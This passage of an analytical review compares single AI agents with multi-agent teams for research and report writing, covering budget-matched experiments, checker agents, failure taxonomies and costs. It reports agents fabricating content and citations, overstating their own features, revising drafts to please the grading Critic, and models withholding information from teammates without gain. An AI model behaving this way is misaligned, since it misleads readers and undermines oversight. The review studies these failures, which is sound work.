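Tran and Kiela tested their prediction by giving a single agent and five kinds of team the same budget of thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. Prompts and final answers did not count towards the budget. The models were Qwen3-30B-A3B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models answered multi-hop questions from FRAMES and the four-step part of MuSiQue. Such questions require several linked facts, as in "Which river runs through the birthplace of this film's director?"

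In the sequential team, a planner divided the question into steps for a chain of workers. In the subtask team, workers solved separate parts in parallel. The role team had two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic. In the debate team, two agents answered and then criticised each other, and in the ensemble, several agents answered independently. In every team, a final agent combined the results or chose among them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four models and both collections.

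| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

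The single agent had the best average at every budget from 500 tokens up. Most teams beat it at 100 tokens, but that budget leaves almost no room for useful reasoning. At 10,000 tokens, three of the teams came within a point of it, but the sequential team, which is most like a chain of researcher and writer, was still about four points behind. The one consistent exception was debate with Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, which beat the single agent at every budget, by 47.0% to 41.9% at 5,000 tokens.

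The budgets were upper limits, and the single agent often stopped well short of them. With Qwen3 on FRAMES and a limit of 10,000 tokens, the single agent used about 1,300 on average and the debate team about 4,100, yet the single agent scored slightly higher. The comparison is less exact for the Gemini models, because the token counts Google's interface reported did not match the reasoning it displayed. In a test on MuSiQue with no token limit, the newer Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 49.1% as a single agent and 48.9% as a sequential team.

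The multi-hop questions in this experiment differ from report writing. Each has one short answer that a grader can compare with the correct one, the published prompts contain no documents, and the agents had no search tools. A report writer has to choose among sources, apply the same standards over many pages and decide what to leave out, and the experiment tested none of that. Its results count against the idea that dividing up a line of reasoning improves it, but they don't measure how much a writer loses by working from notes.

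Tran and Kiela also tested how damaged a context must be before a team does better than a single agent, using Qwen3 on MuSiQue with 1,000 thinking tokens. When they replaced 30% of the tokens in the reasoning with random ones, the single agent scored 24.3% and the sequential team 21.7%. With 70% replaced, the team scored 22.5% and the single agent 20.0%. Adding up to 30 irrelevant sentences did not put the team ahead. The crossover fits their theory, but they damaged the text of the model's own reasoning, which is a different problem from losing track of a fact in a long set of sources.

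## The case for separated access and checked hand-offs

Anthropic and Cognition disagree about how to divide the work, but both try to get good output from each agent by giving it the right context. Designers who hold the third view expect some output to be bad whatever the context. Waites argues that human organisations do not rely on every employee being careful and honest, and that people who build agent systems should not rely on every agent being so either. They should arrange the system so that another agent, or a test in ordinary code, checks each agent's work before it reaches the reader.

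Waites borrows the economist Herbert Simon's argument for working in stages. In it, two watchmakers assemble watches of 1,000 parts. One has to start again after every interruption, while the other builds stable units of ten parts and loses only the unit he is working on. Even when interruptions are modest, the second works about 4,000 times as fast. A report built from finished notes and sections has a similar advantage, provided someone tests each note and section before adding it.

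Hiding information from agents needs a further justification. Tran and Kiela's reasoning implies that an ideal checker never does worse with more to read, because it can ignore whatever doesn't help. Apart from saving tokens, withholding text from a critic is useful only if real models fail to ignore unhelpful text.

### Auditing and blind review

Auditors call the principle separation, or segregation, of duties. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) sets internal control rules for US federal agencies, and under its *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), managers consider whether different people should hold authority, custody and accounting. In a purchasing office, one employee might approve payments, another hold the cheque book and a third keep the accounts. A clerk who did all three could pay an invented supplier and hide the payment in the books. GAO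 also recommends considering a similar separation for computer systems, so that no one person controls all the critical stages of a process.

An agent that searches, takes notes, writes and approves its own draft is in that clerk's position, although its faults are usually mistakes and not fraud. GAO concedes that separation can't fully prevent fraud, because employees may collude. The corresponding weakness is worse among agents, because two copies of the same model can make the same mistake without any contact.

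Blind review withholds information that might bias a judgement. *Pandora's Box* describes an experiment in which researchers at the University of Innsbruck invited reviews of an economics paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known former student of Smith's. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name, some saw only Inoua's and some saw neither. The version with Smith's name got the highest marks. *The role of author identities in peer review* reports that a randomised trial at a 2017 data-mining conference also found a bias towards famous authors and top institutions. Other researchers have raised concerns about the trial's design.

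Aczel, Barwich and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *The present and future of peer review* that blinding human reviewers is often hard. Blinding an agent is easier. Waites's critic, for example, has no function for retrieving the sources. But whether a paper is right depends far more on its sources than on its author's name, so the evidence from blind review supports hiding a draft's author better than it supports hiding its sources.

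### Waites's document system

Waites's Perseverance Composition Engine uses both kinds of separation. Three of its seven agents write and judge the text. The others clarify the user's request, route the work, organise the documents and condense long histories.

| Agent | What it can read | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Composer | Sources, specification, earlier feedback | Writes and revises the draft |
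| Corroborator | Sources, specification, draft | Rejects the draft if any factual claim lacks support |
| Critic | Specification, draft | Scores the draft from 0 to 100 |

The Corroborator checks the Composer's draft first. If the draft fails, the Corroborator returns it with an explanation of what the sources do not support. If it passes, the Critic scores how likely a reputable journal would be to accept it. A draft that scores below the threshold, usually 85, goes back with comments, and the cycle starts again.

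In the Merrowby case, the Corroborator could compare the draft with the town's web page and reject the figure of 42 minutes. It would pass the corrected figure of 24 minutes, which the page supports. The Critic might then object that longer sleep alone does not settle whether later starts help. The Composer still has the page, so it could add that the pupils' marks did not change. The best argument for having both checkers is that a source check can pass every sentence of a draft that leaves out something important.

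The separation may be less complete than the table suggests. Waites writes in one place that the Critic sees only the draft and the specification, but elsewhere lists a function that lets it retrieve feedback documents, including the Corroborator's reports, which could reveal what the sources contain. All the agents also share a prompt that describes the whole team, so the Critic could infer that any draft it receives has already passed the source check. A designer who removes an agent's function for reading the sources also has to check whether their contents appear in anything else the agent reads.

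### Results from 474 tasks

Waites ran the system on 474 small writing tasks in January and February 2026, using models from the Claude 4.5 family. It completed 327, or 69%. Another 86 failed, 60 ended early and one was still running. Tasks that reached an acceptable draft took 4.3 rounds on average, and completed tasks cost an average of $0.29 in model fees.

The Corroborator reviewed 733 documents and classed 381 of them, or 52%, as fabricated. A document gets this label if it contains a single unsupported claim, even if that claim is only overstated or is actually true. The Corroborator rejected drafts in six consecutive projects in which the system wrote about its own features. One draft said the agents routinely consulted earlier work, when a user had told the system to do so on a single occasion. Other rejected claims described features that the supplied documents did not adequately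 explain. Waites fixed the problem by improving the documents, without changing the software.

Tossing a coin would also produce a near-even split between acceptance and rejection, so the split doesn't by itself show the genuine quality control that Waites sees in it. Finding out how often the Corroborator was right would require comparing a sample of its verdicts with the sources, and Waites reports no such comparison. The 52% also counts successive drafts of the same text separately, so it doesn't mean that half the finished documents contained fabrications.

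Scores rose by an average of 24.9 points between the first and last drafts of the 98 tasks with full records. Part of that rise follows from the stopping rule, which sends back any draft that scores below 85 until it passes or the task ends. The Composer was also revising to meet the objections of the same Critic that gave the scores, so the rise shows that the Composer learned to satisfy the Critic. A human reader might not have preferred the later drafts.

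In one case, the Composer was given an impossible task. It had to summarise the themes and concepts of a literature review, but it received only a raw search transcript of titles, authors and snippets. It first invented themes, which the Corroborator rejected. It then admitted the mismatch and asked for clarification, but this also failed because there was nothing to check. Its third attempt, a plain bibliography, passed the source check but scored only 28. In the fourth round it refused to invent a synthesis and offered four alternatives, and the Critic gave it 85. A fifth version, which presented the refusal as a success for the institution and suggested how to prevent such tasks, scored 92.

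Waites attributes the refusal to the structure of the system and stresses that nobody explicitly told the agents to refuse. But the Composer's prompt expressly forbids fabrication, and the prompt shared by all the agents requires them to acknowledge uncertainty. The Corroborator's rejections may well have enforced those instructions when the Composer first ignored them, which would be useful in itself. The system also had access to Waites's theory of institutions during this task, which could explain why a refusal in that theory's terms scored so well. Waites mentions an earlier case in which an agent moved towards refusal without the theory, though other differences make the cause hard to isolate.

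No control group did the same tasks without the separation. Waites proposes two comparisons: one agent playing all the roles, and a team told not to read certain documents that the software still lets it open. Until someone runs them, we can't tell whether the divided access mattered or whether several rounds of revision would have done as well. The results also come from one model family, with a user supervising throughout.

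The system wrote the paper that describes it, including the evaluation of its own logs from roughly 500 writing projects. Waites directed the work, corrected errors and takes responsibility for the result. The paper therefore shows what the system can produce under close supervision, but is a poor independent test of whether the system judges its own work well.

### Hiding the writer's history

Other experiments have varied what a reviewer sees. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 items (code, technical documents and presentation scripts), then planted five errors in each. The same model reviewed them under four conditions. The table gives the share of the 150 planted errors it found, the share of the errors it reported that matched a planted one, and F1, which combines the two and is high only if both are high.

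| What the reviewer saw | Errors found | Correct reports | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finished text only, in a new session | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| The whole conversation that produced the text | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| The text and the original request, in a new session | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| The whole conversation and a first review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

Only the top and bottom rows clearly differ. A second review in the old session did worse than a review in a new one (p = 0.004). The new session did not reliably beat a single review in the old session (p = 0.26) or one that included the original request (p = 0.057). Song first reported that the new session beat all three, but withdrew the broader claim after finding that the results varied between runs and that one run's records could not be verified. Language may also account for some of the difference, because the reviews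 in the old session were in Korean and those in new sessions were in English.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports similarly small effects from hiding the original requirements from a reviewer. F1 fell by 0.2 points for the strongest group of models and rose by 2.2 and 3.0 points for two weaker groups. Nobody tested whether these differences could be due to chance, and the largest gain shrank to 0.9 points when failed sessions were counted as zero.

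Seeing another agent's verdict may do more harm than seeing the request. In a pilot in *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), one agent reported problems in three pieces of work, a second checked the reports after seeing the first agent's conclusions and reasons, and a third made the final decision. The second agent confirmed all 15 reports, including some that were open to dispute, and the third accepted them all. The pilot did not have the second agent judge the same problems without seeing the conclusions, so some of the agreement may have been justified.

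*Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes an agent system that gives its verifier the claim, the evidence for it and the requirement it must meet. The system withholds the writer's full history, because a verifier that saw it would tend to adopt the writer's assumptions. It also avoids asking the verifier to solve the whole problem again, since a second unconstrained attempt can introduce errors of its own. Waites's Corroborator takes much the same approach when it compares a draft with its sources.

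Song's experiment can't show whether withholding source documents from the Critic improves its judgement of an argument, because the reviewers had none in any condition.

### Thirty agents and a check at every hand-off

ScientistCrew relies less on hiding information from agents and more on checking what they pass to each other. Nguyen and Bagci organise its 30 agents into nine teams. Each agent passes on its work as a typed file, which has a fixed form and required fields, and never as free text. A Python program checks the file before the next stage begins. If a check fails, the file goes back to the agent that wrote it, with the reason, for up to two rounds of repairs.

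Nguyen and Bagci's rule is to let code decide whatever code can decide. Besides recomputing the numbers, the program applies tests like these:

| Hand-off | Condition for passing |
|---|---|
| Facts about the experiment | Each one quotes the code or settings file it comes from, word for word |
| Notes on a cited paper | Every quotation occurs in the abstract that the program downloaded |
| Statistical comparisons | A result marked significant has a p-value below 0.05 |
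| Ledger of permitted claims | Each claim has its evidence, scope and strength attached |
| An auditor's findings | Each one quotes a sentence that really is in the paper |

Agents still decide whether a cited paper supports a sentence and whether a claim goes beyond its evidence. The code can only enforce the form of their output. For example, it can reject a finding about a sentence that doesn't exist, but it can't check whether a finding about a real sentence is fair.

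A typed file would have helped with the note on Merrowby. If the file had required the number of schools, the measurement method and every outcome, the researcher could not have left those fields blank. But it could still have entered sleep as the only outcome, and a program that checked only whether the field was filled would have accepted the entry.

### Stopped and planted errors

Across five runs, the checks stopped 85 errors, and Nguyen and Bagci report that the agent responsible fixed the problem each time. The largest group of errors concerned layout, such as a figure printed pages away from its first mention. Incomplete notes and badly formed files were also common. False statements about the world were a minority. The count includes every failed check in every round of repairs, so one error can be counted more than once.

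Three of the checks also raised eight false alarms in total. One check misclassified a statement that a result was *not* significant as a claim that it was. Another rejected exact quotations because the text extracted from a PDF contained joined letters and line-break hyphens. Nguyen and Bagci corrected the checks and added tests for these cases. Deterministic checks give the same answer every time, so an error in one can recur until someone notices it.

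It is also unclear how much of the value of deterministic checkers comes from using code. A program that recomputes a number has the raw results, which a reviewer reading the finished paper usually lacks. *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (2026) raises this problem about its own comparison, in which a deterministic checker and a model had different information. Researchers would have to give both the same information before crediting the advantage to the method of checking.

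Nguyen and Bagci tested the two agents that make the harder judgements by planting errors in one finished paper. They changed five citations to papers that did not support the text and broadened six claims beyond their evidence. In all three repetitions, the citation auditor flagged every false citation and the claim auditor flagged every broadened claim. The citation auditor raised no false alarms on six untouched citations per repetition. The claim auditor raised two false alarms across the three repetitions, with 19 untouched claims in each.

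Eleven errors in one paper are too few to give a reliable detection rate, and some were easy to catch. One altered sentence contradicted itself by calling two changes "significant improvements" and then stating that both intervals included zero. Others claimed a result for both datasets when the recorded results supported it for only one, a conflict that an auditor with those results could see directly.

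### The audit by hand

People found a different kind of error in finished papers, most often overreach. Two raters checked two papers by ScientistCrew and three by a single Claude Code agent, without being told which system had written which. They found five sentences that overreached and one citation that only partly supported its sentence. Of the 618 numbers they examined, one was wrong, a p-value in a paper by the single agent.

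Both systems had written papers on two of the tasks, one about mislabelled training data and one about unequal class sizes. The table shows the errors found among the items checked.

| Task | System | Wrong numbers | Faulty citations | Faulty claims | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | ScientistCrew | 0 of 71 | 0 of 11 | 2 of 48 | 2.63 million |
| Wrong labels | Single agent | 0 of 85 | 0 of 14 | 1 of 13 | 0.03 million |
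| Unequal classes | ScientistCrew | 0 of 189 | 0 of 14 | 1 of 38 | 3.40 million |
| Unequal classes | Single agent | 1 of 214 | 0 of 14 | 1 of 51 | 0.03 million |

Each system left three errors across its two papers, and the team used about ninety times as many output tokens as the other system. Four papers are too few to show which system is more accurate, but there is no sign in them that the extra work reduced the total number of errors.

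ScientistCrew also used its tokens to study recent papers from the target conference, draw and inspect figures, and run its own reviews. Its final report links each number to the code that computes it and each citation to a database record, so a co-author can check the paper faster. Nguyen and Bagci did not measure how much time this saves. They acknowledge that the checks don't make a paper clear. In another ScientistCrew paper, on image segmentation, the evidence supported the claims, but the abstract omitted the plainest result.

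### An auditor with the same gap

The raters' findings led Nguyen and Bagci to a weakness in their own design. ScientistCrew's paper on wrong labels had made the overreaching claim about "linear classifiers", although the study tested only logistic regression. The claim auditor had matched a sentence like this to a ledger entry about logistic regression and passed it. The entry was correct, but it didn't record that the study had tested no other linear classifier. When the same auditor read the finished paper without the ledger, it flagged the sentence.

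Here, extra information made the auditor worse at checking, as the argument for separated access predicts. The auditor seems to have treated a link to an approved claim as approval of the wording. Adding the missing information to the ledger is a better general remedy than hiding the ledger, because the auditor needs a record of the evidence to catch other errors.

*Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes a similar problem with search results. In its experiments, agents and verifiers received the same tool output, with an important disclosure left out. The verifiers correctly judged that the answers matched the output, but the output was misleading. When they saw the missing information, they reversed their verdicts in most cases.

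Nguyen and Bagci changed the ledger so that it also lists what a study did not test. For the study of wrong labels, the list includes "linear classifiers", with a note that the study tested only logistic regression. Code then rejects a sentence that uses the broader term, unless the sentence cites other work, presents the term as a limitation or names what the study tested. Claims with words such as "all" or "consistently" must come with a count of the settings in which they hold.

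They compared three ways of checking the five papers, using the five overreaching sentences and 173 sentences that the raters had accepted.

| Check | Overreach caught | Accepted sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original auditor | 3 of 5 | 24 of 173 |
| Auditor with the new rules | 4 of 5 | 21 of 173 |
| Code alone, using the auditor's list | 2 of 5 | 12 of 173 |

The improvement is one more sentence caught. Nguyen and Bagci wrote the new rules after reading the raters' labels, so they tested the rules on the same examples that had inspired them. They say the result indicates the direction of the effect but not its size, and they plan to test the rules on new papers.

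Even the check done only by code depends on a model's judgement, because an agent has to write the list first. If the list for Merrowby contained "teenagers" but not "adolescents", the code would stop an overreaching claim that used the first word but let through the same claim worded with the second.

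## When extra agents are worth their cost

A team of agents may beat a single agent only because it used more compute. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of teamwork from the effect of extra compute on a large scale. They gave one single-agent system and four kinds of team the same prompts and tools, and tested 260 combinations of system, model and benchmark, using up to nine models and six benchmarks. The models came from the GPT-5, Gemini 2 and Claude Sonnet families. Newer models have since overtaken even the strongest of them, which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

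### Four kinds of team, six kinds of task

In the independent team, three agents attempt the task without any contact, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. In the orchestrated team, an orchestrator directs three subagents for up to five rounds and combines their results. In the debating team, three agents discuss their answers for three rounds without a leader. The hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets the subagents exchange some messages with each other.

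The table shows the single agent's average success rate and how much it changed with two of the teams. The changes are relative, so +80.8% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Independent team | Orchestrated team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Questions for a junior financial analyst | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across websites | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
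| Terminal-Bench | Jobs at a computer's command line | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks such as email and calendars | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| PlanCraft | Making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

The debating team did best on BrowseComp-Plus (+9.2%) and WorkBench (+5.6%). Averaged over all teams and benchmarks, the change was −0.3%.

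Kim and colleagues read the records of individual runs to find out why the results for finance and Minecraft were so different. On a question about a merger, one subagent could look at news and regulation, another at company filings and a third at the effect on operations. A single agent worked through these topics one after another and covered none of them in depth. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the object. In the team of agents, one researched the recipe, which takes no time to look up, and another checked the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third did necessary work.

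### How equal the budgets were

Kim and colleagues say they matched the maximum number of steps across systems, and they report that each system averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. Their other figures are hard to reconcile with equal token use. The single agent averaged 7.2 turns, the orchestrated team 27.7 and the hybrid team 44.3. The single agent and the orchestrated team had almost the same overall success rate (46.6% and 46.3%), but the single agent had 3.1 times as many successes per token. The orchestrated team therefore seems to have used about three times as many tokens.

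The losses count more heavily against the teams because the teams used extra tokens. Those tokens also make it unclear how much of the gain in finance came from dividing the work.

### What the error amplification factors measure

Kim and colleagues also give each team an error amplification factor, with the single agent set at 1.0. The factor is 17.2 for the independent team, 7.8 for debate, 5.1 for the hybrid and 4.4 for the orchestrated team. The 17.2 cannot mean that independent agents get 17 times as many final answers wrong, because the single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks and even twice that rate would exceed 100%.

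The factors instead estimate how much extra work coordination failures create, judging by the tokens in the records of each run. Kim and colleagues define a separate factor for the final results:

A = team's failure rate ÷ single agent's failure rate

For the independent team, this is 63.0 ÷ 53.4, or about 1.2, and the general range reported is 1.1 to 1.3. The larger factors also did not predict success by themselves once the analysis controlled for each team's other features (p = 0.658).

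An orchestrator did reduce one error that matters in reports, which is failing to use information the agents had already established. The baseline rate of this error was 15.8% to 25.2%. It fell to 8.3% in the orchestrated team but was 24.1% in the independent team.

### The 45% rule

Extra agents have less to add when a single agent already does well, but coordinating them still takes effort. Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents stops helping once a single agent's success rate reaches about 45%. They tested this rule on 16 combinations of model and benchmark, with 20 tasks in each, and it correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94% of the combinations. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), describes the rule as a practical way to choose a system, not as a universal principle.

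Even that may overstate the evidence for the threshold, which depends on a statistical term for how the effect of extra agents changes with the single agent's success rate. This term is no longer significant (p = 0.105) once the analysis accounts for similarities among results from the same benchmark. A related term remains significant (p = 0.004), but it shows only that teams do better on tasks where single agents do better, which is unsurprising. The main results also include exceptions to the rule. The single agent succeeded only about a third of the time on BrowseComp-Plus and Terminal-Bench, yet adding an orchestrator made almost no difference on the first and worsened results on the second.

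### A token ceiling on every conversation

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule in customer service. They consider the earlier budget matching looser than their own because it relied on a maximum number of steps and an average number of tokens. Averages can match even if some attempts use far more tokens than others. They also found no sign that the software had enforced a token limit on each attempt.

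A single agent and a team of three each handled simulated conversations with customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company, with GPT-5.2 playing the customer. In the team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent looked up and changed records, and a third advised on company policy. The single agent did all of this itself.

The single agent ran first, without a token limit. For each combination of model and business, Yang and Shi then set the team's limit at four times the 75th percentile of the single agent's token use per conversation. With GPT-5 mini on airline tasks, for example, the team could use 109,908 tokens per conversation. All three agents shared this limit, and the program checked the remaining tokens before each call and ended the conversation if too few were left. Only tokens that the agents wrote counted, including hidden reasoning and messages to each other.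 In a pilot, the single agent had read 57 tokens for each one it wrote, so if tokens read had also counted, most of the count would have come from the team rereading its prompts.

The budgets therefore favoured the team, but it still did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations that passed the technical checks, and tied in the other. Across all 13, the single agent succeeded in 1,362 of 1,950 conversations and the team in 768. The team typically used 2.8 to 6.1 times as many tokens. It ran out of budget in 666 of its failed conversations, more than half of the total.

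In two combinations, the single agent's success rate was clearly below 45%, so the rule predicts that a team will help. The team instead lost by 13 and 22 points. When Yang and Shi removed the ceiling, the team matched the single agent in one combination, using 5.5 times the tokens, and remained ten points behind in the other.

However, a serious design fault kept the team's orchestrator from seeing the definitions of the second agent's tools, so it sometimes ordered actions that did not exist. Only 25% of its changes went through exactly as ordered, while Yang and Shi had set a minimum of 90% in advance. A fix raised this to 13 of 18 (72%) in a small trial, but they did not repeat the main experiment with it.

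They also built a single agent that planned and reviewed each step as the team did, under the same ceiling. On phone company tasks with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, this agent succeeded 36% of the time, the ordinary single agent 34% and the team 12%. So either the division of work or the missing tool definitions hurt the team in this case, not the additional planning. The choice of simulated customer can also matter. When GPT-4.1 played the customer on airline tasks, the GPT-5 nano team beat its single agent by 10 points, though the two had tied when a different model played the customer.

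Customer service is also unusually hard to divide among agents, because customers reveal what they need a little at a time. Someone who asks for a report usually states the question at the start, so an orchestrator can use it to plan the searches.

### How teams break down

Success rates do not show what went wrong inside a team. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied records of runs from seven popular frameworks for building teams. They closely analysed 150 records, with experts labelling the failures, and identified 14 types of failure in three groups. The experts' labels agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The full collection has more than 1,600 labelled records, and a language model did much of the labelling.

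| Group | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 42% | An agent repeats a finished step or loses track of the conversation |
| Misalignment between agents | 37% | A conversation starts again from the beginning |
| Checking the result | 21% | Nobody checks the output properly |

The shares come from an early version of the work, and *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes them. The final version's shares differ somewhat, so the exact percentages matter less than the general pattern, which is that failures of design and coordination outnumber failures of checking. This suggests that adding a critic would not fix most broken teams. But the shares do not show how many of these failures a single agent would have avoided, and a single agent can also repeat a step or forget what it has done.

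Later work has found that the mix of failures depends on how a team is built. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), repeated steps, lost history and restarted conversations occur in teams that share one process, but not when each agent keeps its own context. Other failures get worse when agents keep private information and act for different people. Kim and colleagues found coordination failure rates of 1.8% in the orchestrated team and 12.4% in the hybrid team, which had the most complicated rules for exchanging messages.

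*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two failures in forecasting teams that could easily occur in a team writing a report. In one, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In the other, agents criticised each other's forecasts until a correct minority view disappeared.

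More capable models do not necessarily cooperate better. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models that were told to maximise their group's revenue and lost nothing by helping one another. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information, although they gained nothing by it. Small rewards for sharing helped those models, and explicit rules for working together roughly doubled the results of models that had lacked the competence to cooperate.

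### Equal tokens, equal money, equal time

A fair comparison has to hold something equal, and which system wins can depend on what that is. Suppose three systems search for studies on school starting times: a single agent with a strong model, a team of five agents with the same model, and a team of five agents with a cheap model. The teams use more tokens for each study they find because they duplicate searches and hand work to one another. All the figures are invented.

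| System | Tokens per study | Price per million tokens | Tokens per minute | Found with 200,000 tokens | Found for $2 | Found in 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One strong agent | 20,000 | $10 | 10,000 | **10** | 10 | 10 |
| Five strong agents | 25,000 | $10 | 50,000 | 8 | 8 | **40** |
| Five cheap agents | 50,000 | $2 | 50,000 | 4 | **20** | 20 |

The single agent does best when all three get equal tokens, the cheap team when they get equal money, and the strong team when they get equal time. The strong team's 40 studies cost $10, five times what either of the others spends in the same 20 minutes.

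Comparing a team with a single agent at equal token counts is the right test of whether dividing the work helps in itself, but researchers disagree about which tokens to count. Tran and Kiela counted only thinking tokens, whereas Yang and Shi counted everything the agents wrote.

Someone paying for reports will care more about money, and the increase in dollars can differ from the increase in tokens even for the same runs. In one of Yang and Shi's combinations, the team used 2.8 times as many tokens as the single agent, but the whole experiment cost only 1.4 times as much, partly because the bill included the simulated customer. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares six programs that design teams automatically with a much simpler method, in which one model answers five times and the most common answer wins. The automatic teams cost up to ten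 times as much in dollars and usually did no better, except on very hard mathematics with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A report writer can't use the simple method directly, because five drafts of a report won't contain identical answers to count.

Replacing some of a team's agents with cheaper ones saves money but can lower quality. On BrowseComp-Plus, seven orchestrated teams with mixed models scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams that used only the stronger model. Kim and colleagues, who ran these tests, also swapped the roles within a pair of models and found that the team did better with the stronger model as subagents and the weaker one as orchestrator. Anthropic's research system used the opposite arrangement in 2025, with its strongest model as the lead agent.

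*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured teams building apps and found that total token use kept rising as the team grew, although tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents. Customers pay for the total, so counting tokens per agent can make larger teams look more economical than they are.

Comparing systems given equal time matters most to someone waiting for an answer, and is most likely to favour a team. Tran and Kiela, Kim and colleagues, Jwalapuram and colleagues, and Yang and Shi did not make this comparison. Anthropic reported a 90.2% improvement but published no control for tokens, money or time. A complete comparison would also count the time of the people who use the result. ScientistCrew's ninetyfold token use could still be worthwhile if its links from numbers to code save a co-author a day of checking.

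### Which tasks should gain

The best predictor of whether extra agents will help is whether the parts of a task can be done separately. Jwalapuram and colleagues built a test in which several investors have bought and sold shares, and the system must work out who reached a profit target first. Each investor's case needs several steps in order, but no case depends on another. In a team designed by experts, one agent extracted the prices and another did the calculations for each investor, while ordinary code ran the cases in parallel and compared the results. This team gave better value than the five-answer vote with the stronger models, though not with GPT-4o. The automatically designed teams failed to take advantage of the separate cases, which shows that the work must also be divided sensibly.

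A gain is also more likely if a single agent often fails, if each agent can return a short result that keeps what matters, and if someone can check the combined result. The number of tools a task needs is a weaker guide. Kim and colleagues suggest that teams struggle when a task needs many tools, but the effect is no longer statistically significant when they allow for similarities among results from the same benchmark (p = 0.205). The debating team gained on WorkBench, which had the most tools.

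| Feature | Research | Writing | Criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate parts | Often, by subject or place | Seldom, because sections must agree | Often, claim by claim |
| Room for improvement | On hard or broad searches | Hard to measure | Depends on the errors left in the draft |
| Short results to pass on | Yes, notes with sources | No, each section is long and reflects many choices | Yes, a list of faults |
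| Results that someone can check | Partly, by opening the sources | Only in part, since good structure has no simple test | Partly, by comparing objection and source |

Research has the most of these features, though the measured gains vary. Kim and colleagues later tested three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus. Adding an orchestrator and subagents raised the success rate from 45% to 48% with GPT-5.2, from 36% to 44% with Gemini 3 Pro and from 34% to 48% with Gemini 3 Flash. With 100 questions, the GPT-5.2 gain is small enough to be chance. The independent team's poor result in the main experiment suggests that it is not enough to send out several researchers and paste their notes together.

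Writing lacks most of the features. A second writer can save time, but at the risk of the conflicts that Yan describes.

Several critics can split the work of checking individual citations or numbers, but to notice a contradiction between distant sections, a single critic has to read both. A critic is also less useful when nearly every claim in the writer's draft is already correct, because it costs almost as much to run as it would on a worse draft, and a larger share of the problems it reports will be false alarms.

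## Where factual errors enter between source and draft

How much a critic can contribute depends on how many errors reach it and what kind they are. A sentence may cite a source that doesn't exist, cite a real source that doesn't support it, or be false whether or not the source supports it. Studies from 2026 report very different rates for these failures, so a single "citation error rate" means little.

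### Sources that do not exist

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tried to open the web addresses that ten models and research agents had cited. They looked up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and classed it as invented if the archive had no copy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search had the lowest share of invented addresses (3.0%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research agent the highest (13.3%). Dead addresses, whether invented or once real, made up 5% to 18% of the total. About two thirds of the dead addresses from OpenAI's deep research agent had once been real pages. A real page that the archive never saved also counts as invented, so some of the rates for invented addresses may be too high, although Rao and colleagues call them lower bounds.

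The models are old, and dead links are easy to reduce. Rao and colleagues gave three models a short program that checks web addresses and let them correct their own answers. Confirmed dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% with GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program could not classify another 10% to 20% of addresses, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors.

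### Sources that do not support the claim

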